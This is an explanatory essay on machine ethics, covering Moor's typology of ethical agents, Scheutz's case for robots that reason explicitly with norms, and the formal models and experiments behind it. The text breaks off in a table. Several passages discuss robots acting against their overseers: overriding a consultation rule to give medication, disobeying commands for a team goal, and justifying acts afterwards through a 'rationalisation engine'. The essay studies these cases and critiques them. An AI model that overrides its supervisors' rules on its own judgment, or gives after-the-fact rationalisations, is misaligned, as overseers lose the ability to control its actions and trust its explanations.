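# Matthias Scheutz's Case for Explicit Ethical Agents in Autonomous Robots

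## Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Machine ethics studies how to make machines behave acceptably toward people. Matthias Scheutz, a roboticist at Tufts University, holds one of the field's more demanding positions. In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), he argues that robots deployed among people risk causing harm unless they have moral competence, the ability to judge situations by norms and values and to decide and act accordingly. The term "explicit ethical agent" comes from the philosopher James Moor of Dartmouth College, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006.

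A norm is a community's shared standard for what one must, may or must not do in a kind of situation. People judge moral behaviour against norms, so Malle and Scheutz, in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, treat mastery of a system of norms as a requirement for moral competence. In a robot, that mastery would have to be part of the cognitive architecture, the general software design that combines perception, memory, reasoning and action in one agent. Scheutz wrote in 2017 that no existing cognitive architecture had even rudimentary moral competence.

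### The four kinds

The weakest kind is the ethical-impact agent, which is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, gives the example of a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar are a more serious example. Camel racing in the Gulf states commonly relied on child riders, whose lightness let the camels run faster, and some of these children worked in slavery or something close to it (University of Oxford, 2017). The robots have reduced the demand for child riders, even though nothing in how they work concerns children.

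The impact can also be bad. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, describe an assembly-line robot whose work is blameless but puts a human worker out of a job. Moor also imagines a program with the millennium bug, which stored years as two digits and so treated dates after 2000 as earlier than those of the 1990s. The program changed from an ethical-impact agent to an unethical-impact agent at the end of the century, even though its code stayed the same.

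An implicit ethical agent is a machine that does no moral reasoning itself but has safeguards built in by its designers. Moor's examples are cockpit devices that warn pilots when the ground or another aircraft is too close, and cash machines, which must pay out the right amount, check that the customer has the funds and often cap the daily withdrawal. Moor calls these "designed reflexes". Designers can also build in unethical behaviour. A virus that makes a home computer send spam, for example, turns it into an implicit unethical agent.

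Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, reason from it about what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles. In 2007 Moor could find them only in fiction. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories have three ranked laws. A robot must not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Moor does not think the laws would work. Taken literally, the first would require a household robot to leave home to prevent harm around the world, or to block its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. But he does adopt Asimov's design, in which the robot consults principles before it acts.

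Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements and can often justify them, but in addition they have consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor describes explicit agents as acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics. The contrast resembles Immanuel Kant's between doing something because it is one's duty and doing what duty happens to require. A cash machine that pays out the right sum acts according to a principle of honest dealing, but only its engineers reasoned from that principle. The machine has just the checks they built into it. One of Asimov's robots has the principle itself, so it can reason from it in a case nobody described to it in advance.

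### Why explicit agents are the target

Moor's reasons for aiming research at explicit agents are partly strategic. Such robots would be sophisticated enough to matter in practice and to interest philosophers, but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. He considers full agents too ambitious a goal, at least for now, and thinks that aiming only for implicit ones is to be "content with too little", because robots will need more ethical capability as they become more autonomous. In his 2009 restatement, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor points to military drones operating near civilians.

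The strategy depends on explicit agency not requiring consciousness or free will. Moor defends this separation by analogy with chess. A chess program has neither, yet it plays well because it receives the relevant information and processes it properly. The analogy supports his point, but it leaves open how anyone could tell that a robot was doing ethics well, since ethics, unlike chess, often has no agreed result.

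In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), Dennis and Slavkovik consider implicit agents clearly preferable where they can be built, because engineers can evaluate the machine's moral choices during construction and give assurances about its conduct. They reserve explicit agents for settings too unpredictable or complex for that. Their disagreement with Moor is smaller than it looks, because the robots Moor has in mind will work in such settings.

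### Judging a robot by its justifications

Moor proposes judging whether a robot is ethically competent by gathering evidence, much as one would about a person. Observers could compare the robot's decisions with human judgements about what it should have done, or they could ask the robot for its justifications and assess those. Moor prefers the second method because ethical standards are somewhat fuzzy and allow for disagreement, so a mismatch with one human judgement proves little. If the robot's justifications were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, observers could infer its competence inductively, one area of decision at a time.

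Competence would not by itself entitle a robot to decide. Even if a robot might choose a person's next meal well, the person could still reasonably want to choose it. As a case for letting a robot decide, Moor gives disaster relief after Hurricane Katrina. Human coordination failed badly, and a robot might have distributed aid, and even decided whom to help first, more competently and fairly.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, criticise the test by justification. Different ethical theories can recommend the same action for different reasons, so a good reason for an action need not be the reason the machine acted on. A machine with a sufficiently advanced "rationalisation engine" could give respectable reasons for most or all of what it did. They argue that the causal chain that produced the behaviour is what matters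 for analysing harm. They also cite Scheutz's 2016 article with Thomas Arnold, *Against the moral Turing test*, on the limited diagnostic value of such tests. The objection seems right about justifications that a separate component produces after the fact. It is much weaker against a robot whose stated reasons are a record of the steps that led to the decision, and whether anyone can build such a robot is a question about its architecture.

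### Where implicit ends and explicit begins

Scheutz's argument depends mostly on the boundary between implicit and explicit agents, which Moor drew loosely. In 2007 Moor allowed that the difference "may in some cases be only a matter of degree", but the 2009 version omits this. In the 2007 account, an explicit agent has general principles or at least acts as if it had them. Moor also left open how a machine might get ethical knowledge. Programmers could write a large script that selects and processes the relevant information, or the machine could acquire ethical insight through neural network training or simulated evolution. It may be hard to identify any principle in a trained network, though, in which case an observer can judge only whether the machine acts as if it had principles.

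Dyrkolbotn and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit agents more precisely, by what the machine is able to do. An agent fulfils an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate that expectation. A toaster that electrocutes someone is defective rather than guilty of attempted murder, even if it can also recommend breakfasts intelligently. An explicit agent evaluates for itself whether an action is acceptable, so it might judge wrongly or break a minor rule for a good reason, as when a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident.

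They also give a formal version. In slightly simplified notation, for a given choice, let *A* be the set of actions open to the machine, *G* the set that people's expectations permit, *M* the set that the machine treats as permitted, and *C* the set that would count as malfunctions because the manufacturer has promised they will not occur. No action in *G* is a malfunction, and if an action is in *G*, so is every action that people regard as ethically equivalent to it.

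The machine is implicitly ethical with respect to this choice if three things hold:

- everything in *M* is also in *G*;
- the actions outside *M* are exactly the malfunctions, *C*;
- people regard all the actions in *M* as ethically equivalent, so the machine is not discerning between better and worse.

It is explicitly ethical if these hold instead:

- whenever the machine permits an action, it permits every action that people regard as ethically equivalent;
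- whenever the machine treats two actions as equivalent, people's expectations permit both or neither;
- at least one action lies outside both *G* and *C*, which means the machine could do something wrong without being broken.

No machine can be both an implicit and an explicit ethical agent with respect to the same choice. If it is implicit, *M* lies inside *G*, so every action outside *G* is also outside *M* and is therefore a malfunction. But explicit agency requires a wrong action that is not a malfunction. The definitions apply choice by choice, so a single robot could still be implicit about one matter and explicit about another. This fits Moor's remark that one agent may belong to several kinds.

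They give the example of a floor-cleaning robot whose maker cannot guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. If the robot is an implicit ethical agent, its owner must supervise it, and blame for an accident goes to the developers or the parents. If it reasons about consequences and generally avoids such pushes, people can ask whether it had a good excuse when an accident happens. Ordinary product liability suits the first robot, but they argue that the second calls for something closer to a standard of due care.

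This definition awkwardly classes as implicit some robots that Moor would call explicit. If a robot stored its norms as readable rules, reasoned from them and weighed them when they conflicted, but engineers then proved that it would never do anything forbidden, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would have to call it implicit because it could no longer go wrong. They treat people's inability to predict or control a machine as evidence of its autonomy, so a machine could change category when its engineers come to understand it better. In an earlier chapter, *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz adopts Moor's categories by name and stays closer to Moor, asking for explicit representations of norms and explicit reasoning with them.

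Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, requires less of an explicit ethical agent. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield describes a robot with a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that estimates the consequences of each possible next action. The robot then chooses among the actions by fixed rules for minimising harm. It cannot justify its choices afterwards, and Winfield calls it an "ethical zombie". He nevertheless counts it as explicit because he thinks simulating and evaluating outcomes amounts to reasoning about ethics. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reject that kind of inference. In their view, a machine that merely computes which action maximises some utility is implicit, just as a pocket calculator is. Moor's preferred test could not be applied to Winfield's robot, though its choices could still be compared with human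 ones.

Researchers still disagree about which systems are implicit and which are explicit, so the label alone is a poor guide to what a robot can do. Highstead, West and Schellinck, in a 2020 conference paper, classify agents by software structure. They call an agent implicit if it lacks a distinct set of moral functions that gives feedback on planned actions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is such a set of functions. It intercepts a weapon system's proposed use of lethal force, reasons from prohibitions and obligations, and vetoes violations. Dennis and Slavkovik list the governor among explicit systems, along with ETHAN, a program that ranks plans by the seriousness of the ethical concerns they violate. But the paper by Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, which Slavkovik also co-wrote and which appeared the same year, gives a vehicle with Arkin's governor as an example of an implicit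 agent and refers readers to the ETHAN work for another.

### Top-down and bottom-up

A separate distinction is based on where a machine's norms come from. In top-down machine ethics, programmers choose moral principles or rules and write them into the machine. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral behaviour from examples, feedback or experience. Hybrids combine the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues trace this division to work by Colin Allen and others in 2005.

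A machine can be built top-down without being an explicit ethical agent. Engineers wrote every rule in a cash machine, for example, but it reasons about none of them. GenEth, by contrast, reasons explicitly with a principle that was learned. Its developers gave it a framework of duties that can outweigh one another, taken from the philosopher W. D. Ross, and then used machine learning on professional ethicists' judgements to obtain the principle, which ranks actions. GenEth can also show how two options compared on each duty. Tolmeijer and colleagues accordingly chose the 49 papers for their survey by requiring each system to be explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, whether its methods were rule-based or data-driven.

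### The typology under the EU AI Act

The same survey faults Moor for never defining "agent", so one can dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, tests the four kinds against the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that imposes duties on AI systems according to their risk, and finds them still useful for telling passive artefacts from decision-making ones. Czyszczoń classes most current AI, including autonomous vehicles and content filters, as implicit agents, because their moral behaviour comes from safety constraints rather than deliberation about values. On this account, explicit agents remain largely a research programme. To keep the typology useful to regulators, Czyszczoń would also grade each system by its complexity, autonomy and predictability. This proposal is conceptual, and its thresholds still need empirical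 work.

The addition addresses a problem that Czyszczoń concedes, which is that Moor's categories weaken for generative systems, whose outputs may go beyond any boundary their designers set. The stricter definitions do not solve this problem. Nobody can guarantee such a system's conduct, so it is not implicit in the sense of Dyrkolbotn and colleagues. They also do not count a learning algorithm as explicit if no one can formulate a theory of ethical action that explains what it does. They write that such a machine is sufficiently autonomous but not sufficiently ethical.

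## Scheutz's argument that built-in safeguards are not enough

Scheutz directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts and wrote the 2017 article while leading a project funded by the US Navy. The Office of Naval Research announced the grant in 2014. Smithsonian Magazine reported that it gave five universities $7.5 million over five years to study whether machines could learn to choose right from wrong. The psychologist Bertram Malle of Brown University and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute led the project with Scheutz. Malle made the case for it to Kevin Stacey of Brown: "Keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical." Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* lists the project's aims as identifying what human moral competence rests on, modelling it, and demonstrating robots that can reason ethically in practice.

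Three papers from 2014 led up to the article. Scheutz makes the argument most fully in his 2016 Springer chapter. *Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle) puts the chapter's main example into formal logic, and *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divides moral competence into components.

Scheutz's article appeared in a special issue on cognitive systems, a field that still pursues AI's original goal of reproducing the full range of human intelligence. In *Editorial Introduction to the Special Articles in the Winter Issue*, guest editors Nirenburg and Clark (2017) write that the article covers autonomous cars, assistive robots and robot companions. Morality is part of every level of society, from etiquette to law, so Scheutz expects people to hold robots to norms too, and calls for moral competence in every cognitive system meant for human social settings.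 The claim that no architecture yet had this competence implies a high standard, because it must also apply to DIARC, the architecture of Scheutz's own laboratory, which had been adding moral checks to it since 2014.

### The premises

The chapter's argument has four steps:

1. Robots increasingly decide for themselves what to do.
2. The world is open. Things happen that designers did not anticipate, and nobody can imagine every use people will find for a robot.
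3. Built-in safeguards prevent harm only in the situations that designers considered.
4. Robots that have only such safeguards, Moor's implicit ethical agents, will therefore sometimes harm people. They will not notice the harm, so they cannot learn from it.

Scheutz considers a ban on autonomous robots unrealistic and concludes that the only other way to minimise harm is to build morally competent ones. These robots would detect and resolve morally charged situations much as people do. A situation is morally charged when what the robot does or fails to do can harm someone.

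The chapter illustrates the fourth step with cases that Scheutz calls hypothetical but not unlikely. In one, a cat jumps onto a stopped robot vacuum cleaner. When the robot starts moving quickly, the frightened cat leaps off and sprains its ankle. In the other, a warehouse worker is about to dash past a delivery robot when the robot's obstacle avoidance detects someone nearby and stops it abruptly, so the worker runs into it. The warehouse case supports the argument better because the safeguard itself causes the injury.

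Both cases support the third premise, but they support the conclusion less strongly because the robots fail at perception and prediction, not moral judgment. The vacuum cleaner does not detect the cat on it, and a weight sensor with a gentle start might have prevented the injury. The warehouse robot needed to predict better where the worker was going. Scheutz could fairly reply that designers tend to think of such fixes only after an accident, and that the next accident will be different.

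The point about learning is also weaker than it looks, because even if a robot cannot detect harm and correct itself, its manufacturer can collect accident reports and update every robot of that model. This works for sprains and collisions but less well for emotional harm, which Scheutz also counts. In one of the chapter's cases, a robot doll's realistic crying makes a toddler cry, and the manufacturer might never hear about it. In another, a factory robot misunderstands a command and then understands even less as its instructor gets angry. If harm includes frustration, the fourth premise is almost certainly true, but a morally competent robot would cause some harm too. Scheutz accepts this and asks only that designers minimise harm.

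Scheutz also claims that any ordinary decision can become morally charged. Scheutz and Malle's method for constructing such cases is to start with a decision that affects several people and give each available action consequences that harm somebody. If acting and not acting both cause harm, the robot faces a dilemma as soon as someone orders it to do either. The method shows that dilemmas can arise anywhere, but not how often they do. Their frequency matters when the demand for moral competence covers every robot in a social setting, since a maker of vacuum cleaners could reasonably ask how much harm that competence would prevent.

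### Why simple repairs fail

Scheutz spends much of the chapter arguing against the simpler solution of keeping the robot's existing decision-making and adding a moral check. He describes a series of such fixes in the abstract, but they are easier to follow when applied to the elder-care robot that the chapter introduces later.

This robot looks after a largely immobile person at home. It must keep the person's pain as low as possible, and it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the person is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be appropriate and have no medical side effects, but it cannot reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down.

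Suppose the robot has a rule to do action *A* in situation *S*. The simplest repair is a list of impermissible actions, *ImpAct*, which the robot checks before it acts. If the list includes giving medication without consulting, the robot withholds the drug. It may then do nothing while the person suffers. The designer can add inaction to the list, which forces the robot to do something else, such as turning the person over in bed. But that may also be impermissible, for example if it would injure them.

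A more general repair is to have the robot work out everything it is permitted to do and choose the best option:

*PermAct(S)* = {*A* : *A* is applicable in *S*, and *A* is not in *ImpAct*}

An action is applicable if the robot's ordinary decision mechanism already treats it as a candidate. The repair works as long as at least one applicable action is not on the list of forbidden actions. If giving medication, doing nothing and turning the person over are all on the list, the rule has nothing to select. The robot then does nothing, even though inaction is forbidden.

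The designer could program the robot to fall back on utility, the numerical score it uses to rank actions, whenever no action is permitted. But that score may reflect battery use and time and not how badly each action would wrong somebody, so the highest-scoring action could be the morally worst one available. Scheutz also cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle that rights trump utility. If killing a person is never acceptable, the robot should not do it, however high the action scores.

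Scheutz has several objections to the last repair, which is to include moral costs in the utility function. The robot may not know how much harm an action would do. Finding out may be dangerous, as when a military transport robot with wounded people on board detours into enemy territory to see whether it could rescue another soldier. The calculation may take too long in an emergency, and designers cannot do it in advance for situations they have not foreseen.

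The robot must also combine moral costs with ordinary ones. Scheutz imagines two cost assignments that have the same moral costs but different ordinary costs. The robot carries a severely wounded person to hospital under one assignment, but under the other it calls for help and waits because carrying the person would take too much energy. Intuitively, energy should not count here, though it may well count on an ordinary errand. The weight on energy would have to depend on how morally serious the situation is, which the moral costs were already supposed to capture.

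Unlike the earlier objections, which show that the repairs fail logically, these last ones are about practical difficulty. An engineer could answer the energy example by having the robot compare the moral harm of its actions first and use energy only to break ties. But two actions would rarely be equally harmful, so the robot might drain its battery to spare someone a trivial annoyance.

### The elder-care case in numbers

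The robot's decision can depend on a single weight. As an invented example, suppose pain is scored from 0 to 10, and it falls to 2 with the drug and stays at 8 without it. Let *w* be the moral penalty for giving medication without consulting. The total is then 2 + *w* for giving the drug and 8 for withholding it. The robot chooses the lower total, so it gives the drug if *w* is below 6 and withholds it if *w* is above 6.

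| Invented weight on consulting | Cost of giving the drug | Cost of withholding it | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 5 | 7 | 8 | Give |
| *w* = 7 | 9 | 8 | Withhold |

The patient, the drug and the broken connection are the same in both rows. A programmer has no obvious way to measure whether 5 or 7 is correct. Ordinary factors such as energy use can also reverse the result. If *w* is 5 and fetching the drug adds 2 units of energy, the total for giving it rises to 9, and the robot leaves the person in pain to save power.

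This problem applies to any robot that decides the case, not only one that uses a utility function, because the robot has to rank pain relief against consultation somehow. A programmer who writes "severe pain outranks consultation if the drug is safe" has made the same choice in words. The advantage of the written rule is that a nurse could read it, see its safety condition, and object.

Scheutz thinks a human carer's decision would probably depend on how severe the pain was, and possibly also on the carer's empathy, willingness to ignore strict orders and ability to justify the violation afterwards. He thinks people in such cases reason with explicit representations of obligations, norms and values. In his earlier experiments with mixed human-robot teams, people accepted a robot disobeying commands for the sake of the team's goal as long as the robot justified it.

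Explicit norms alone do not settle the case, though. In the logical version, one norm obliges the robot not to give the drug without permission, and another obliges it to give the drug to someone in pain. The robot has no permission and the person is in pain, so the robot is obliged both to give the drug and not to give it. Scheutz and Malle acknowledge that reasoning with explicit obligations can fail to produce any action the robot can perform.

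They suggest a solution based on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot cannot reach the supervisor, so it cannot have an obligation to obtain permission. It drops that obligation, then also drops the ban on giving medication without permission, and records this reasoning to show the supervisor later. The second step does not follow, because the robot can obey the ban by withholding the drug. The derivation also doesn't depend on the drug being harmless, so the same steps would lift the ban on a dangerous one. A sensible exception would have to depend on the drug's safety and the severity of the pain, and somebody would have to write those conditions into the norms.

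The laboratory's first implementation begins with the simplest fix, a list of impermissible actions. A component of DIARC checks each action in a plan against the list and, if the action is on it, searches for a permitted alternative. If it finds none, it queries the robot's moral reasoner, if there is one, about whether breaking the prohibition would be less bad than obeying it. The plan fails unless the reasoner recommends an override. The hard cases therefore go to the moral reasoner, whose workings the paper does not describe.

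### Whether people hold robots to norms

The 2017 article also depends on the premise that people will have normative expectations of robots. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues tested this in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), using two online experiments with 316 participants in total. They adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway vehicle so that it kills one person instead of several. In their version, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in a coal mine sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes. The train will hit a wall and kill the four miners unless the agent switches it to a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

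Across agents, 71% of participants in the first experiment found the sacrifice permissible. In the second, participants learned what the agent had done and judged whether it was morally wrong and how much blame the agent deserved, from 0 to 100. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, give these results:

| Agent and decision | Judged it morally wrong | Average blame |
|---|---|---|
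| Human diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
| Human does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

Participants were thus willing to judge a robot morally. They expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. By these figures, they still blamed the robot somewhat more for acting than for not acting, although Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, later summarised the finding the other way round.

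The difference between judgments of humans and robots depended on the story's wording and the robot's appearance. Scheutz and Malle ran a version with 199 participants in which hitting the single miner slowed the train, making the death a means of saving the four. Participants judged humans and robots alike, with 36% calling the sacrifice wrong and 16% calling inaction wrong. Scheutz and Malle concede that the 2015 story was slightly ambiguous about whether the death was a means or a side effect, and that the new wording also put more stress on saving lives. In the later studies with pictures, the difference appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one, and wording that emphasised the victims could remove it.

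A broader pattern held up better in Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz's *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), which found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed robots more for failing to intervene. Some participants refused to judge the robot morally, saying that it lacked moral or mental capacities or that its designers were responsible. In Japan, 39 of the 240 people who read about a robot (16.3%) refused, compared with an average of 32% in three earlier US studies.

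Most people, but not all, apply norms to an imagined robot. This supports Scheutz's premise about people's expectations, but engineers cannot learn from it how to meet them, because participants read a short text about a decision and knew nothing about the software that produced it. The 2015 result is also in tension with the chapter's aim of resolving dilemmas as humans do, because a robot that copied a conscientious human might do something people would blame a robot for doing.

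Dilemmas are also an odd test of competence as Scheutz defines it. In RPI's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong*, he describes moral competence as an ability concerning "laws and societal conventions on which humans tend to agree", whereas the chapter treats dilemmas as cases where human judgement varies. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz want researchers to look beyond short encounters with a single robot. They imagine a household robot whose young playmate pushes it in frustration. A parent angrily pulls the child away, and the robot shows a game on its screen and invites the child onto its warm lap. Nobody has to choose whom to save, but over months such a robot could come between parent and child, and a check on each separate action could easily miss this.

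### From failed safeguards to explicit norms

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that built-in safeguards will sometimes fail. Designers have options between moral competence and prohibition, which Scheutz treats as the only two choices. They could give the elder-care robot a second way to contact a supervisor, or the supervisor could approve certain safe painkillers in advance. The philosophers Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins later criticized this part of the argument, holding that preventing harm is a matter of safety and does not require a machine that reasons morally.

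A robot could instead use a learned policy. Training on many examples can produce a mapping from situations to actions that handles new cases reasonably well without a stored list of norms. The chapter's repairs are all rules or utility functions, so their failure is not evidence against learned policies. Scheutz objects that learning gives designers less control and opens up new ways for the robot to decide badly. That is a good reason to want norms that people can read, but it does not show that a learned policy would do more harm than an explicit reasoner in unfamiliar situations. Only comparing the two could show that, and the chapter does not compare them. The systems would not both need to contain norms, because they could be judged against an external standard. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for decision-making agents, uses trolley-type scenarios and a hierarchy of norms, such as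 minimising harm to humans, in this way.

Scheutz's positive argument for explicit norms is that people use them to resolve dilemmas. But he also concedes in the chapter that nobody yet knows what makes up human moral competence. Scheutz and Malle mention the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that people's justifications for their moral judgements are rather sparse. If Haidt is right and much of human moral judgement is intuitive, imitating people might not produce a robot that reasons from explicit norms.

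The largest gap concerns perception. When discussing repairs, Scheutz explicitly sets aside how a robot perceives that a situation is morally charged and infers which actions are permissible. Yet the cat and the warehouse worker got hurt because the robots did not recognise what was happening. A vacuum cleaner with an explicit norm against hurting animals would have started up just as fast if it had not detected the cat, or had not known that sudden movement frightens cats. In the logical version of the elder-care case, Scheutz assumes that the robot has already observed the person's pain.

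The open world is therefore a problem for explicit agents too. *An AI Ethics Course Highlighting Explicit Ethical Agents* uses Scheutz's article to make the point that a robot reasoning from principles could deal with situations its designers did not anticipate. This is a real advantage, since one norm against injuring people covers far more cases than a rule about stopping near obstacles. But the norm covers only the cases in which the robot can tell that someone is about to get hurt. "How to detect a morally charged context" is the first open research question the chapter lists. The Navy project planned a fast first layer of reasoning to flag ethically charged situations, and that layer would have to cope with the same unforeseen events that defeat built-in safeguards.

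## How a robot could represent norms, reason from them and explain itself

Malle and Scheutz's 2014 framework has four components of moral competence: a system of norms with the vocabulary to discuss them, moral cognition and emotion, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. A cleaning robot would need most of these if it found a puddle it couldn't vacuum up without damaging itself. It would have to recognise the situation, activate the norms that apply, notice that its duty to clean conflicts with its duty to avoid damage, choose between them, and tell its owner why it left the puddle.

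### What a norm looks like in software

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more exactly, as an instruction to perform or not perform an action *A* in a context *C*, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other, while taking milk in coffee is just a common preference. A robot that only counted what people do would confuse the two.

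They suggest writing a norm as *D*(*A*, *C*), where *D* is a number from 0 to 1. An action is prohibited at 0, optional at 0.5 and prescribed at 1. Values in between correspond to phrases such as "frowned upon" and "suggested". The robot needs these degrees because sometimes every available action violates some norm, and it must compare how bad the violations are.

The proposal also uses a confidence interval around *D* to represent how widely people follow a norm. This seems to mix up disagreement within the community with the robot being new to it. Either could make the interval wide, and the robot should probably act differently in the two cases.

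Norms depend heavily on context. When Malle and colleagues asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene. A robot therefore needs to store many norms but use only a few at a time. It could gather features of its surroundings until one context seems likely, then activate the norms for that context. Or individual features, such as somebody else's phone or a person giving a speech, could each activate norms directly, without the robot classifying the whole scene.

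Both methods require good perception. In 2019 the authors thought machines could not yet recognise the relations that define many contexts, such as who is doing what in which role. Computer vision has improved a lot since, but their advice to start with a limited setting, such as a nursing home, still makes sense for a robot that can hurt people.

Once active, prescriptions give the robot goals, permissions let it continue with the goals it has, and prohibitions stop it. Comparing every possible plan with every prohibition would take too much computation. Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot first compare a goal with the shorter list of things it ought to do in its current context, and ask a person if the goal is not on the list. But the robot would have to ask most often in the unforeseen situations that motivate Scheutz's argument, and the elder-care robot with the broken connection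 could not ask anyone.

### Refusing an order

Many of a robot's decisions begin with somebody telling it to do something. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts an order to do X:

1. Does it know how to do X?
2. Is it physically able to do X?
3. Can it do X now, given its other goals?
4. Does its social role oblige it to do X for this person?
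5. Would doing X violate a norm?

They added a first version of these checks to DIARC. The fourth and fifth questions come together in one rule:

*obl*(*α*, *φ*) ∧ ¬*per*(*α*, ¬*φ*) ⇒ *goal*(*α*, *φ*)

Robot *α* adopts *φ* as a goal if it has an obligation to bring *φ* about and does not have permission to leave *φ* undone. The obligation comes from the speaker's role. A supervisor can give ordinary orders, but only an administrator can order certain goals. The permission comes from a single safety principle, which lets any agent decline a goal that could harm somebody, including the robot itself.

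Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near the edge of a surface. The robot sits and stands when told to. When the operator tells it to walk forward, it accepts the goal at first, but the walking program switches on the sonar and detects no support ahead. The goal fails, and the robot refuses, explaining that there is no support ahead. It also stores this as a belief. When the operator repeats the order, the robot infers from the belief that walking could harm it, so it doesn't accept the goal and replies that walking is unsafe. After the operator promises to catch it and gives the order again, the robot walks.

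The promise works because the rule about edges has an "unless" clause. Walking forward with no support ahead may harm the robot unless there is an exception, and the promise provides one. Writing norms this way is convenient because a programmer can add exceptions without rewriting the rule. But none of the published rules check whether the person can catch the robot or is telling the truth.

The safety principle is also cruder than the graded norms in the 2019 paper. Any possible harm to anyone makes a goal unsafe, and the robot always refuses when it is permitted to. If it had a rule that smoke can damage robots, it would refuse to enter a smoky room to fetch a person, and it would have no way to compare the damage to itself with the harm to the person.

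A refusal is more useful if it changes what the human does next. The laboratory studied this with a task in which a participant orders a Nao robot, controlled by a hidden experimenter, to knock down coloured towers of soda cans. In Briggs and Scheutz's 2014 experiment, participants were less likely to go through with the order when the robot protested and showed distress. Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, then compared a small humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one. Both protested verbally, and the robot's appearance had no significant effect on what participants did or on how much agency they attributed to it. These were initial results, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

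Participants in both experiments heard the robot speak, so its voice might have mattered more than its objection. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested this and found evidence that a protest in words can work without being spoken. As far as these experiments show, a robot that protested for a bad reason might be just as persuasive as one with a good reason, so it is important that somebody can check the reason.

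### Choosing between conflicting norms

The order-checking rules cannot handle a real conflict between obligations, and standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, handles one very badly. If a robot ought to do *φ* and ought to do *ψ*, the logic implies that it ought to do both. If doing both is impossible, every statement follows from the combination, so the logic implies that the robot ought to do everything, including injure its owner. Logicians call this normative explosion. They can block it by weakening the logic, but only by giving up principles that otherwise look obvious, such as "ought" implies "can".

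In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) avoid the problem by having the robot calculate which norms to suspend, and for how long. They combine two standard tools, linear temporal logic and Markov decision processes. Linear temporal logic is ordinary logic with operators for time: *G* means "at every step from now on", *F* "at some future step", *X* "at the next step" and *U* "until". A Markov decision process models the robot's world as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another. The model also includes which basic statements, such as "the rooms are clean", are true in each state.

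A norm is a pair ⟨*w*, *φ*⟩, where *φ* is a formula in temporal logic and *w* is a positive number for the norm's importance. The simulated cleaning robot has up to four:

- keep all rooms clean: *G* roomsClean, weight 1;
- do not get damaged: *G* ¬robotDamaged, weight 200;
- do not injure humans or allow them to be injured, weight 40,000;
- do not talk to humans while they are speaking, weight 5.

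Earlier planning methods looked for the behaviour most likely to satisfy all the formulas. These methods fail when no behaviour can do this, because every behaviour then has a probability of zero and the planner cannot rank them. The cleaning norm alone causes this problem, since the human keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the robot keep or suspend each norm at each step. The software converts each formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether the robot is still on course to satisfy it. If the robot suspends a norm, its automaton stays where it is for that step and the robot incurs the norm's weight as a cost. The total violation cost is

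*V* = Σ *γᵗ* *cₜ*

where *cₜ* is the combined weight of the norms suspended at step *t*, and *γ* is a discount factor of 0.99 that makes later violations count slightly less. The planner looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected *V*.

In the puddle example, the robot has only the first two norms. The puddle evaporates in three steps. If the robot waits, it suspends the cleaning norm for those steps, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701. If it vacuums up the water, it violates the norm against damage, for a penalty of 200. So it waits, and if the human makes a mess in the other room in the meantime, it cleans that.

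Two other scenarios involve broken glass, which damages the robot if it vacuums and injures the human if they walk in:

| Situation | Cost of each option | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Wait: 2.97; vacuum: 200 | Wait |
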